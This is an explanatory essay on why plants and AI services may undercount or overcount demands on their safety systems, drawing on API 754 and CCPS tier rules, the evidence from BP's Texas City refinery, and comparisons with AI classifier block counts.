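# Incentives to suppress or inflate counts of safety system demands

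## What a demand on a safety system is and why it is counted

Hazardous operations rely on equipment, and lately on software, that stays idle until something goes wrong. A safety valve on a boiler may stay shut for years and then open because the pressure has climbed too high. Safety engineers use the term *demand* for any occasion when conditions require a safety system to act, whether or not the system then works. The *demand count* is the number of demands recorded over a period for a plant, a company or an AI service.

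The people who produce these counts usually have an interest in the result. A refinery manager looks better when the relief valves have hardly opened all year, while a company that runs an AI chatbot can look better when it has blocked many dangerous requests. How either interest could distort the figure depends on exactly what is counted and who handles the figure.

### Three safety systems

*KPIs for installed SIS*, a set of Honeywell slides by Goteti, describes a pressure vessel with two protective systems. The first is a safety instrumented system (SIS), in which sensors, a logic unit and valves together shut equipment down when a measurement goes out of range. When the measured pressure passes 3.75 bar, the SIS closes a shut-off valve. This automatic shutdown is a *trip*. If the pressure still climbs to 4.0 bar, a *relief valve* opens by itself and sends gas to a flare, which burns it.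 Each opening of a relief valve is a *lift*, so a valve that opens, closes and opens again has lifted twice. The pressures at which the two systems act are their *thresholds*.

A diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows a measurement rising past an alarm level, where an operator should step in, then past the trip level, and finally to the level at which the mechanical device acts. By the time a relief valve lifts, several other safeguards have normally failed to stop the rise.

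An *AI safeguard* is a measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. One example is a *classifier*, a program that scores requests or answers for harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and the classifier scores the request above its threshold, the service withholds the answer. Training the chatbot to refuse such requests and banning the user's account are also safeguards. The harmful request is the demand, even if the classifier scores it too low and the chatbot answers.

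Plant guidance also counts a demand when the safety device fails to respond. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, gives examples of demands that include a relief valve that opens at its set pressure, a relief valve that stays shut when it should have opened, and a compressor that shuts down because liquid has risen too high in the drum that feeds it. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS counts every valid signal that calls on the system, even if the device never responds. It also counts the bursting of a rupture disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure. The *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), from the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body, uses the term "pressure relief device" for both rupture discs and relief valves.

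### Why plants count demands

Most plants have too few accidents for a yearly count to show whether safety is changing. Hopkins, in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the US Chemical Safety Board's inquiry into the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout, gives the example of a site that has one loss of containment in one year and two in the next. The count has doubled, but perhaps only by chance. A rise from 100 to 200 would be hard to explain that way. If events occur independently, a yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. A site that averages 100 events a year will mostly record between about 90 and 110, while a site that averages one or two will vary between none and four without any change in how well it is run.

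Even a whole region may have too few accidents for the count to be useful. Hopkins cites a government study that found 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico from 1992 to 2006, and he considers two or three a year too few. He proposes counting kicks instead, the inflows of gas or fluid into a well that come just before a blowout and happen far more often.

Demands are useful to count because they happen more often than accidents and affect how many accidents to expect. The expected number of accidents a year is roughly the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability that the safety systems fail on demand. Goteti gives the trip on the example vessel a risk reduction factor of 22.7 and the relief valve a factor of 100, so the trip should fail about once in 23 demands and the valve about once in 100. If the two fail independently, both should fail together about once in 2,270 demands,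 though neglected maintenance could disable both. A plant could run such a vessel for decades without seeing the double failure, but its staff would see demands on the trip much sooner. Halving those demands would halve the expected accidents, as long as the devices stayed as reliable as before.

Luck is another reason not to wait for accidents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, observes in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) that chance alone often decides whether a system failure ends in a minor or a catastrophic outcome. An indicator limited to bad outcomes therefore misses failures that were just as serious but happened to end well. HSE accepts events with no injury, damage or release as evidence, provided a significant control failed. Demands cover even more events, because they include occasions when the last control held.

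The industry's own scheme has a fixed place for them. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard set of indicators. API published the result in April 2010, and the third edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754* came out in August 2021. It has four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers releases of material with serious consequences, or above a set quantity.
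- Tier 2 covers lesser releases.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems that stopped short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. Demands belong here, together with such things as excursions beyond safe operating limits.
- Tier 4 covers the management behind it all, for example whether staff completed their training on schedule.

A lift normally counts in Tier 3, though one that releases enough material in the wrong place moves up.

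CCPS calls Tier 3 numbers "too facility-specific for benchmarking", and API (2024) uses the same phrase in its slides explaining the standard. API (2012) explained in a presentation to the Chemical Safety Board that some plants do simple blending while others run violent reactions at extreme temperatures and pressures, and each needs its own barriers. A site with hundreds of relief valves on fast reactions will have more lifts than a tank farm, but you can't tell from the difference which site has better managers. So API requires every company to have Tier 3 indicators and lets each company define its own.

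As a result, outsiders rarely see Tier 3 figures. Companies with 91% of US refining capacity sent API their data for 2011, according to API's presentation, but the annual survey covers only Tiers 1 and 2. Each site must report its Tier 3 figures to its own employees every year but can choose whether to share them with its neighbours.

The IChemE Safety Centre, which the process industries fund and lead, includes demands on safety-critical equipment in its *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) and expects common metrics to make effective benchmarking possible. Shared definitions would help, but they would not remove the difference between a reactor and a storage tank, so API's caution about comparison seems right on that point. A plant's demand count is best compared with its own count in earlier years.

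### Two readings of one count

If a plant records more relief valve lifts this year than last, the hazard upstream may be growing, so that the ordinary controls fail to control the pressure more often. Each lift can also be seen as the safeguard working and preventing an accident, and both interpretations can be true of the same events.

In the vessel example in Goteti's slides, a lift at 4.0 bar is a success for the relief valve but usually a failure of the trip, which should have stopped the pressure rise at 3.75 bar. The trip may have worked, though, if there was a fire under the vessel, which would keep heating it after the shut-off valve had closed.

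Plants mostly emphasize the hazard that a demand reveals. CCPS classes demands as near misses, and it treats a large or rising number of near misses as a warning that managers should act on before something worse happens. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), which set up CCPS, lists relief device activations among the most effective metrics for improving performance. In their public reports, AI developers mostly emphasize the safeguard, and present totals of blocked requests or banned accounts as a sign that the protections work.

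A count of demands alone doesn't show whether the hazard has grown or whether the safeguard works. Judging the hazard also requires knowing how much activity produced the demands. A chatbot that doubles its users will receive more harmful requests even if the users are no worse than before, and a plant that starts up a new unit will have more trips. Judging the safeguard requires knowing how often it failed. The IChemE Safety Centre accordingly keeps "demand on SCE" (safety-critical elements) and "barriers failing on demand" as separate metrics. With both, a plant can calculate the fraction of demands its barriers failed to meet. If a company publishes only the number of requests it blocked, nobody can calculate that fraction, because the requests that got through are missing.

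The same ambiguity has confused the industry's terminology. Engineers call an indicator "lagging" if it records what has already gone wrong and "leading" if it gives advance warning. API's 2024 slides classify Tier 3 as leading. CCPS says that a near-miss count could be defined as lagging, and that many companies use it as a substitute for a leading indicator. Hopkins finds the terms so confusing that he doesn't use them.

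CCPS also notes that the number of reports tends to go up when a company starts a near-miss programme. It regards this as a good sign, at least at first, because people have begun to notice and write down events that they used to let pass. The count may therefore rise even if neither the hazard nor the safeguard has changed.

### From event to published number

Several things have to happen before a demand turns up in a published figure. The event takes place, somebody or something detects it, somebody records it, somebody classes it as a demand, and the organisation publishes the total. Each step from detection to classing can lose some of the events that reached it, so the shares multiply:

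reported count = true demands × share detected × share recorded × share classed as a demand

People can miss a demand even where the instruments are good. Hopkins recounts that on the night of the Macondo blowout the drillers took about 40 minutes to recognise a kick, and that a little over a month earlier another kick on the same rig went unnoticed for 33 minutes. The instruments had captured the data both times. On a plant, operators may see no sign that a relief valve has lifted briefly into a closed pipe unless the valve has its own sensor.

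Missed demands are harder to count in AI services. If a relief valve sticks shut, a separate pressure sensor can still show that the vessel went past 4.0 bar. In an AI service, the classifier that should stop a harmful request is often also what counts it. A harmful request that scores too low gets an answer and looks like ordinary traffic, so it enters the count only if someone later finds it another way, such as by reviewing stored conversations. For such a service, the share of harmful requests detected is nearly the same thing as the quality of the safeguard.

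*Recording* depends on people wherever events are not logged automatically. One witness from the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that drilled the Macondo well, said he had become "somewhat immune" to its frequent gas alerts. According to Hopkins, the crews did not normally regard gas releases during drilling as significant or reportable. He explains that this gas is mostly a routine product of drilling and not a precursor to a blowout, so the case shows only how detected events can go unreported once they become familiar. CCPS suggests a crude but useful check on the record: a company should have few Tier 1 events, if any, relative to its Tier 3 events. A company with a handful of serious releases and hardly any recorded near misses has probably left near misses out of its records.

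*Classing* means deciding what the event was. An engineer has to judge whether a valve opening was a demand or part of planned work, and the written rules leave some room for interpretation. At an AI company, a person or another program has to decide whether a blocked request was really harmful. Someone must also decide whether a user who rephrases the same request ten times has made one demand or ten.

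The formula has no share for publication, which is a different kind of choice. An organisation can publish the total, publish it only for some sites or products, or keep it private, as usually happens with Tier 3 figures. An outsider who gets the total cannot tell from it whether a fall came from fewer true demands or from a smaller share being recorded.

The formula leaves out *false alarms*, which have to go in as an added term:

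reported count = (true demands × share detected × share recorded × share classed as a demand) + false alarms counted as demands

In a plant, false alarms are called *spurious trips*, which a fault in the safety system causes when no dangerous condition is present. The shut-off valve in Goteti's example closes when it loses power. This is a sensible design because it leaves the vessel in a safe state, but it also means that a loose wire can trip the vessel at normal pressure. CCPS's requirement of a "valid signal" should keep such trips out of the count for mechanical shutdown systems, if whoever keeps the log distinguishes them from true demands. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is a *false positive*, a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or flags, such as a pharmacology student's question about how nerve agents affect the body. False alarms are added to the product because they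 do not arise from true demands, so a plant or chatbot that met no danger for a year could still report a count above zero.

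## Why plants leave relief valve lifts and trips unreported

A plant counts a relief valve lift or a trip as a demand only if somebody records it, and the people best placed to do so often risk harm to themselves by recording it. Trips are hard to leave out, because they stop output and managers want to know why. A brief lift may not interrupt production, so if the valve has no sensor, the lift is recorded only if someone notices it and decides to write it down.

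Much of the evidence on why plants leave lifts and trips unreported comes from BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, operators there overfilled a distillation tower while starting up the isomerisation unit. Three relief valves opened and sent liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects relief discharges, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on computer histories, emails, audits and bonus plans. Its evidence about motives mostly concerns injuries and incidents in general, so applying it to lifts and trips requires an inference. The report also describes dangerous events that never reached the refinery's safety records.

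### Events missing from the Texas City records

The investigators documented eight serious incidents involving the isomerisation unit's blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. Six produced a flammable vapour cloud at or near ground level, and two caused fires. Three appeared in no BP database, and staff had reported the other five as environmental releases. BP and the previous owner, Amoco, investigated only two or three of the eight (the Board gives both figures).

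At least one of the eight incidents was a lift. In February 1994, operators spent 24 hours trying to lower the liquid level in another tower on the same unit. A blocked pump was filling the tower while the level reading stayed at 91%, and three relief valves eventually opened. That lift got an incident report. The three incidents missing from the databases may or may not have been lifts, since operators can also drain liquid into a blowdown drum on purpose.

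The start-up records are stronger evidence, because investigators could compare what the instruments had stored with what people had reported. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) covers 16 earlier start-ups of the tower since 2000. The pressure reached at least double its normal value eight times, and the liquid level was too high 13 times. BP investigated none of these start-ups. According to the final report, the level rose above the range of the measuring instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups over five years, and stayed there for more than an hour in nearly half. Operators did not report these high levels, and managers did not look them up in the computer history.

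Few of those start-ups could have added to a count of trips, because the tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level. A plant with fewer safety systems records fewer demands on them, however often the dangerous condition arises. Exceeding a safe operating limit would still count as a Tier 3 event, but BP had set no such limit for the level in this tower.

The refinery had a computer programme that recorded when a unit ran outside its limits. Repeated or prolonged running past a "not to exceed" limit was supposed to lead to an incident report. Nobody ever switched on the feature that would have reported these events to operations managers. Refinery managers nevertheless cited the programme in their safety assurance reports to BP's head office as an important way of controlling risk.

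These gaps could have arisen without anyone hiding anything. An operator who has seen the level run high in most start-ups has little reason to think the next one is worth reporting. But other records at the refinery were false. The Board's lead investigator told the public in 2005 that, before the fatal start-up, managers turned technicians away and signed off instrument tests that had not been done.

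The refinery was able to keep counts. In 2004 its staff filed 48,000 observations under a programme for observing how people worked, which did not normally cover process safety. According to the investigators, BP did not see that the blowdown drum's design was unsafe because it lacked trend data on the drum.

### Bonus and pay

In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), Hopkins argues that once a safety figure has consequences for people, such as affecting their pay, they have an incentive to manage the figure instead of the thing it is meant to measure. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, gives the same warning about both sanctions and rewards in its booklet on indicators. Havtil also acknowledges that there is little systematic research on indicators in the petroleum industry, so the warning rests more on cases and on experience in other fields than on measurement.

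In his paper on the Macondo blowout, Hopkins describes how people suppress counts of safety events. "The simplest strategy is to discourage reporting," he writes, and people can also manipulate how they classify an event. His example is lost-time injury statistics. He thinks well kicks are harder to suppress because they are relatively unambiguous. Trips are also harder to suppress, since they leave a record in the control system and reduce the day's output. A brief relief valve lift is more like a minor injury, because the plant may learn of it only if someone reports it.

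Hopkins's 2009 paper distinguishes indicators that count safety work, such as the number of people trained, from indicators that count failures. A manager can increase the number trained in good conscience by shortening the course. A failure count is harder to improve without real change, because understating it "requires some element of dishonesty", so Hopkins considers failure counts the safer choice for bonus schemes. His argument works well for a device that fails a scheduled test, since somebody would have to write down a false result. It is weaker for lifts, because a supervisor who never asks about them and an operator who thinks a two-second lift too trivial to log can together keep the count low without lying.

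At Texas City, most of the workforce received a bonus based on the refinery's overall performance. Cost leadership accounted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year, which excludes deaths. Managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environment typically counted for less than 20%. The safety measures in those contracts were deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents. Neither scheme included a process safety measure, so a relief valve lift did not by itself reduce anyone's bonus. The refinery is therefore evidence of how pay affected injury figures, and only indirectly of how it might affect demand counts.

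Before the explosion, the refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, even though three people had died there in 2004. In July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager thanked his supervisors for safety efforts that had led head office to raise everyone's bonus scores.

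The safety measure mattered a surprising amount for its 10% weight, when cost had a weight of 50%. Hopkins attributes this to praise and reputation. People take a bonus as a sign that they have done well, especially when it follows a review in which the boss congratulates them. Top executives earn so much from shares that a safety bonus can hardly affect them in any other way. If he is right, giving a safety measure a low weight in a pay formula doesn't ensure that people will avoid manipulating it. A manager might care about a demand count that had no effect on their pay if the boss praised low counts.

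It is less certain that people at Texas City suppressed injury reports. Hopkins writes only that the bonus seems to have driven down the *reported* rate. BP's outside review panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, seems to have taken the improvement as real. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel credited BP with "significant improvements in personal injury rates" but faulted the company for treating them as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The three deaths in 2004 cast some doubt on the record low injury rate, but they are too few to settle whether minor injuries were going unreported.

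Meanwhile, loss of containment incidents, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. According to the Board, BP tracked this figure without managing it. Nobody's bonus depended on it, and staff evidently did record hundreds of releases a year. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but the refinery's equipment was also spending more time out of service over the same period, so containment probably did get worse.

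Until 2003, bonuses also partly depended on how many process safety action items, such as repairs ordered after an audit, the refinery had closed. The refinery closed 95% of them in 2002 and 79% in 2004, after the measure had been removed from the bonus formula. The target was 90%. The refinery's process safety manager blamed the removal for the drop. He may have been right that the bonus had led staff to do more of the work. Staff may also have closed some of the earlier items poorly to meet the target, and the investigators found a habit at the refinery of ticking boxes without doing the work. The completion rate alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

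### Investigation work

When a plant's rules require an investigation after each lift, reporting one creates work for other people. If a unit has 40 lifts a year and each takes 20 hours to investigate, the investigations take 800 hours, almost half of one engineer's working year. The easiest way to reduce that work is to report fewer lifts.

The process safety group at the Texas City refinery had little time to spare. Its manager and four coordinators oversaw the safety review of 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes a year, led the hazard studies for all the units, and decided which incidents to investigate as process safety events. A 2003 review found that most areas of the refinery lacked the resources to find the root causes of equipment failures.

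People also stop reporting when their reports lead to no action. At the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions that its process safety investigations had called for, and the isomerisation unit had completed 31%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers this lack of response one reason people didn't report. Staff may also have avoided reports to save investigators' time, but that is an inference from the workload.

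### Lost production

A trip reduces output, and a manager has to account for the loss. At Texas City, plant reliability was part of managers' contracts, and in 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available. In a presentation that July, its managers blamed the missed reliability target on unplanned events in the process units.

This motive is a weak reason to hide a trip, so it probably has more effect on how the trip is explained. When a unit has gone down, a manager will find it more comfortable to report a faulty instrument than a pressure that really got out of control. The category chosen then determines whether the trip counts as a demand.

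Reporting a lift that did not interrupt production raises the question of whether to shut the unit down for repair. In late 2004 the refinery asked the Telos Group to study its safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They concluded that the refinery recognised and rewarded production and budget compliance before anything else. They also heard many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after workers had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". An employee who has been told that several times may well not report the next lift.

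Managers' short tenures made it easier to put problems off. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion. The consultants noted that injuries counted for or against managers "on their current watch", while the results of neglected equipment might come later, under somebody else. The same would apply to lifts, since a manager who investigates a run of them pays for the repairs now and a successor gets most of the benefit.

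### Fear of blame

Fear of blame is the best documented motive at Texas City, because the refinery's own staff wrote it down. The site's safety and environment plan of 15 March 2005 listed among its main risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". In January the maintenance manager had written that the refinery still had some way to go to get "away from a punitive culture". The Telos consultants found that employees felt blamed when they got hurt, and that investigations too often stopped at operator error.

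The fear of reporting extended beyond injuries. In March 2004, a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire. BP's investigation team, which included the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes" and that the site did not encourage people to report bad news. A BP survey the same year found across all its business units that "mistakes may be held against people".

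Management's response to the poor safety record may have strengthened the fear. In 2004 the refinery adopted a "Just Culture" policy, under which managers would punish deliberate rule-breaking but not mistakes. In June its top manager announced that he would speed up the use of punishment to create a "culture of discipline".

A policy of excusing honest mistakes can work where people mostly follow the written rules. In the isomerisation unit, crews had for some time departed from a start-up procedure that did not match how they actually worked. An operator who reported a high level would often have had to admit a deviation as well, and trust a manager to call it a mistake. I expect that reporting a lift carries the same risk, since an investigator will first ask why the ordinary controls let the pressure rise.

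Bad news could also be left out of reports to senior managers. Each year, refineries sent assurance reports to a vice president's staff, who merged them into one document for the next layer of managers. Those managers then compiled a report for the chief executive. The 2004 report described "real advancements" in safety performance but omitted the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. A rise in relief valve lifts could be omitted in the same way.

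The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by Baker, wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. Its members had long experience in the chemical industry, the nuclear navy and accident research, so their opinion deserves some weight, but their evidence came from BP's refineries.

### Environmental liability

A lift that vents to the open air may be a release that the company must report to an environmental agency. Logging the lift creates evidence that a regulator or a neighbour's lawyer could later use, which could be a reason to leave it out.

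At Texas City the legal duty seems to have had the opposite effect, bringing into the records some events that the refinery's safety reporting would have missed. Five of the eight blowdown drum incidents reached a BP database, all as environmental releases. BP's policy required refineries to report chemical releases that a local agency had to be told about, but it had no comparable requirement for process safety indicators.

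Safety regulators posed little threat to the Texas City refinery, and its operators seem to have had more to fear from their own managers. In the 20 years before the explosion, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected $77,860 in penalties from the refinery. It made one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. OSHA's main tool for enforcing its process safety rules was a longer and more thorough type of inspection called Program Quality Verification. Federal OSHA carried out no planned inspections of that type at any oil refinery from 1995 until the explosion.

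For managers, the greater deterrent to reporting may have been the cost of repairs. OSHA had cited a similar blowdown drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then dropped the citation. In 2002 BP considered connecting the tower to a flare and decided against it. A complete record of vapour clouds from the drum would have made that decision harder to defend, but there is no evidence that anyone kept the record incomplete for this reason.

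### Lifts that nobody saw

Some lifts go unreported because nobody knows about them, so the operators on shift are not choosing to hide them. The incentive instead affects managers' earlier decisions about whether to pay for a sensor on the valve or for someone to read the computer history. Better detection raises the count without making the plant more dangerous. A manager whose boss judges him on the count therefore has a reason to postpone better detection, and he can truthfully say that he knows of no unreported lifts.

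The unused reporting feature at Texas City shows that events can go unreported without any plan to hide them. The process safety group intended to track excursions beyond safe operating limits but had not started by the time of the explosion. It had no bonus at stake either way. Neglect would explain the delay as well as an incentive would, and an outsider who saw only the low count could not tell which was the cause.

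### Tying pay to process safety

After Texas City, the obvious remedy was to hold managers accountable for process safety as well as injuries. The panel recommended that a significant proportion of refinery line managers' and supervisors' pay, and of other workers' bonuses, depend on process safety goals. Hopkins supports the idea, arguing that a safety indicator is worth having only if the organisation gives it enough attention to make a difference. He cites the rise from 399 to 607 releases as an example of what happens when an indicator matters to nobody.

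His warning about managed numbers also applies to this remedy. He suggests writing personal goals into each senior manager's contract, on matters the manager controls. A personnel manager, for instance, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are adequately staffed. The goals need not be numbers. In one company he studied, the chief executive set objectives for each direct subordinate and rated the results on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". Such a judgement is harder to manipulate than a count, though it depends on how honest and well informed the chief executive is.

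In 2010 BP adopted the American Petroleum Institute's tier definitions, with an emphasis on the releases in Tiers 1 and 2. A bonus based on those tiers would not directly penalize lifts and trips. It might even encourage people to record them, because a manager who must explain why a release was not counted in Tier 2 could show that it was recorded in Tier 3. Paying for a low Tier 3 count would remove that advantage and give everyone from the operator up a reason not to report small lifts.

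### When counting discourages a shutdown

An operator who sees a level or pressure rising can shut the unit down by hand before any automatic system has to act. If the plant counts manual shutdowns along with trips, this precaution always adds one to the total, whereas waiting may add nothing because the upset may settle by itself.

Suppose a unit has ten such upsets a year and seven would settle without help. An operator who always shuts down early produces a count of ten, while one who always waits produces a count of three, for the upsets that go on to reach the trip. The unit with the lower count is more dangerous, because its trip faces three demands a year and the other unit's trip faces none. If the trip fails about once in 23 demands, like the one in the pressure vessel example, three demands a year would bring a failure roughly every seven or eight years, leaving only the relief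 valve.

At Texas City, the pressure against shutting down came from production targets, and nobody's pay depended on a shutdown count. But the tower had no automatic trip for high level, so on the day of the explosion only a decision by the people in charge could have stopped the filling in time. Where a plant depends on people deciding to shut down, even a small penalty for doing so matters.

Reporting rules can create a similar penalty. When Hopkins compared offshore rules, Norway and Australia required companies to report all hydrocarbon releases, while the United States required a report of a gas release if it triggered an equipment or process shutdown. A crew that kept running during a gas leak could therefore avoid a report that a more cautious crew would have had to file. Whether any crew kept running for this reason is unknown.

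A plant can remove the deterrent by leaving manual shutdowns out of the count. In the example above, this cuts the careful operator's total from ten to zero, but it also removes from the record the ten upsets that made him act.

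## Reclassifying a lift or trip so that it does not count

A logged event enters the total only if someone classifies it as a type that counts. That decision depends on facts that are often uncertain, such as how much gas escaped or whether an instrument read correctly. Someone can therefore remove an event from the count without changing the rules or deleting the logbook entry.

Moving a release from Tier 1 to Tier 2 makes the year's releases look less serious. Moving it from Tier 2 to Tier 3 removes it from the figures that companies send to API. Deciding that it was not a demand can remove it from Tier 3 too.

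CCPS says that different trained people who measure the same event with an indicator should get the same result, and that pressure to reach a particular outcome should not affect it. The decisions described here do not meet this standard, because careful engineers can disagree about them. Both API and CCPS give rules on the quantity, timing, planning and location of a release. API's reporting guide covers only Tiers 1 and 2, so the rules on which trips count as demands come from CCPS alone.

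### How much gas escaped

API classifies an outdoor leak of flammable gas as Tier 1 if at least 500 kg escapes in any one-hour period, and as Tier 2 if at least 50 kg does. It calls these limits "threshold quantities".

Suppose a flange leaks at 0.15 kg a second for an hour. That releases 540 kg, which puts the leak in Tier 1. Nobody can weigh the escaped gas, so an engineer has to estimate the flow, usually from the size of the hole and the pressure behind it. An estimate of 0.13 kg a second would give a total of 468 kg and put the leak in Tier 2.

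The dividing line is about 0.139 kg a second, so underestimating a flow of 0.15 kg a second by 8% is enough to change the tier. Flow is proportional to the area of the hole, so measuring a 10 mm hole as 9.3 mm across lowers the estimate from 0.15 to 0.13. Two honest people could differ by that much over a ragged hole. An engineer who would prefer Tier 2 could get it without inventing anything, by picking the low end of the range that colleagues would accept.

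The limits are also lower indoors, at 50 kg for Tier 1 and 25 kg for Tier 2. API counts a release as indoor only if the structure has four walls, a floor and a roof. A 60 kg leak is therefore a Tier 1 event inside an enclosed compressor house but a Tier 2 event under a shelter with three walls.

If leaking gas catches fire, the event is classified by the cost of repairs, not the quantity released. CCPS gives the example of an 800 kg leak that ignites and does $3,500 of damage. Without the fire it would have been a Tier 1 release, but fire damage puts an event in Tier 1 only if it reaches $100,000, so the leak goes into Tier 2. CCPS reasons that the damage represents all the harm the gas could have done. API excludes lost production, purely cosmetic damage, and the part that failed (unless the fire damaged it further) from the repair cost.

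### The one-hour window

The limits apply to the worst single hour. If the same 540 kg escapes evenly over two hours, no more than 270 kg escapes in any hour and the leak belongs in Tier 2. The leak would have to last almost eleven hours to fall below Tier 2. In one of CCPS's examples, operators discover that an open valve has been sending natural gas to a vent for six months. About 450 tonnes escaped, but the rate was roughly 100 kg an hour, so the event is in Tier 2.

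Often nobody knows when a leak began. CCPS describes an operator who finds a 10-barrel spill of solvent that was not there on the previous round, two hours earlier. The Tier 1 limit for this solvent is 7 barrels in one hour. If the company assumes that all 10 barrels escaped within one hour, the spill is a Tier 1 event. If it assumes a steady leak that began just after the previous round, 5 barrels escaped each hour and the spill is a Tier 2 event.

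CCPS calls the choice "a company decision" and describes the one-hour assumption as more conservative, but elsewhere in the same guide it tells companies to assume one hour whenever they cannot determine the duration. Both a manager who wants the lower tier and a colleague who disagrees can therefore cite the guide.

CCPS requires a company to make the same choice whenever reliable data is missing. A manager who assumes that an awkward spill lasted two hours and that the next one lasted one hour violates the guidance, and a reviewer could catch this by comparing the files. But a company that always assumes the longer duration will report fewer Tier 1 events without breaking any rule.

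Poor records can also lower the tier. In another CCPS example, propylene leaks at 113 kg an hour for 20 minutes, then at 23 kg an hour for 70 minutes after operators partly close off the line. About 53 kg escapes in the first hour, which is just enough for Tier 2. If the plant had known only that 64 kg escaped over an hour and a half, it could have used an average rate, which CCPS allows when a release lasts more than an hour and its pattern is unknown. That average is about 43 kg an hour, which is below the Tier 2 limit.

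### Where a relief valve sent the gas

A relief valve changes the calculation completely. API puts a discharge from a pressure relief device in Tier 1 or Tier 2 only if it passes the quantity limit and also has at least one of four consequences:

- Liquid falls out of the cloud to the ground.
- The discharge reaches a potentially unsafe location.
- People on the site have to shelter or evacuate, unless the order was only a precaution.
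- Someone takes measures to protect the public, such as closing a road, even if only as a precaution.

The same test applies when a safety instrumented system or an operator's emergency action releases the gas.

API defines a location as unsafe if the discharge creates a hazard at ground level or on a raised work platform, whether or not anyone is there. It excludes places the company already knows might be exposed, provided the company controls access to them with a permit system or barriers with warning signs.

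CCPS gives the example of a relief valve that discharges more than the Tier 1 quantity near a platform on the next tower. If the wind carries the gas to the platform and the company controls access, the lift counts in neither tier, even if an authorised worker is standing there and escapes unharmed. If the wind carries the gas there but access is uncontrolled, the lift is a Tier 1 event, even if the platform is empty. If the wind blows the other way, the lift counts in neither tier, even with a worker on an uncontrolled platform.

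For the 540 kg in the earlier example, the results are as follows.

| Event | Most gas in one hour | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Flange leaks for an hour, flow estimated at 0.15 kg/s | 540 kg | Tier 1 |
| Same leak, flow estimated at 0.13 kg/s | 468 kg | Tier 2 |
| Flange leaks 540 kg evenly over two hours | 270 kg | Tier 2 |
| Relief valve lifts, gas reaches a platform with open access | 540 kg | Tier 1 |
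| Relief valve lifts, gas reaches a platform with controlled access | 540 kg | Neither; Tier 3 if the company counts it |
| Relief valve lifts, gas disperses above the plant | 540 kg | Neither; Tier 3 if the company counts it |

The relief valve cases depend on facts that are hard to recover. By morning nothing is left to measure, so somebody has to reconstruct the cloud's path from wind records and a computer model, and decide whether the permit system controlled access in practice or mainly on paper. If the shift supervisor ordered everyone indoors, the lift stays out of Tiers 1 and 2 as long as the order was a precaution. API's example is a company that orders all its workers to shelter before it has assessed the danger to them. It would be harder to call the order a precaution if somebody had already established that the gas was drifting towards the workshop.

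The exclusion is reasonable because engineers design relief valves to release gas, and API assumes that they have chosen a discharge point where the gas will disperse safely. A lift through a high vent is less dangerous than a leak of the same size beside a walkway. But all three lifts in the table could have come from the same rise in pressure, and they are equal evidence of how well the plant controls that pressure. An engineer tracking that hazard needs the Tier 3 record. CCPS says only that a company "may choose" to count a demand when a lift sends about 136 kg of propane through a vent without harm.

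### Whether a trip was a real demand

A compressor trips because its instruments show too much liquid in the drum that feeds it. An engineer has to decide whether the liquid was really there. If the level instrument had drifted and was reading high, the trip was spurious and no longer counts as a demand.

When the drum has two separate level instruments, the engineer can compare them. The control system's history may also show whether the flow into the drum had increased. With only one instrument, the evidence that the demand was real comes from the device suspected of being faulty. A technician who tests it two days later may find a fault that began after the trip, or miss an intermittent one. Where the evidence is balanced, a manager's preference for reporting a faulty instrument rather than an uncontrolled process could decide how the trip is classified.

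CCPS's wording also leaves some room for interpretation. Its "valid signal" requirement applies to mechanical shutdown systems, whereas it counts an activation of a safety instrumented system when the system detects a measurement outside the acceptable range. A trip caused by a faulty sensor meets that definition in a sense, so one plant might count it while another leaves it out, and their totals would differ although their equipment behaved the same way.

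Relief valves can also open without a real demand. CCPS gives the example of a valve that opens at 30% of its set pressure because its pilot, a small valve that controls the main one, has frozen. The release exceeds the Tier 1 quantity, but CCPS keeps it out of Tier 1 because it had none of the four consequences, and adds that the opening pressure has no bearing on the tier. The opening pressure does affect whether the lift was a demand, since CCPS's examples of demands are openings at the set point. An engineer who concludes that a valve opened early therefore removes a demand from the count and attributes the lift to the valve instead of the process.

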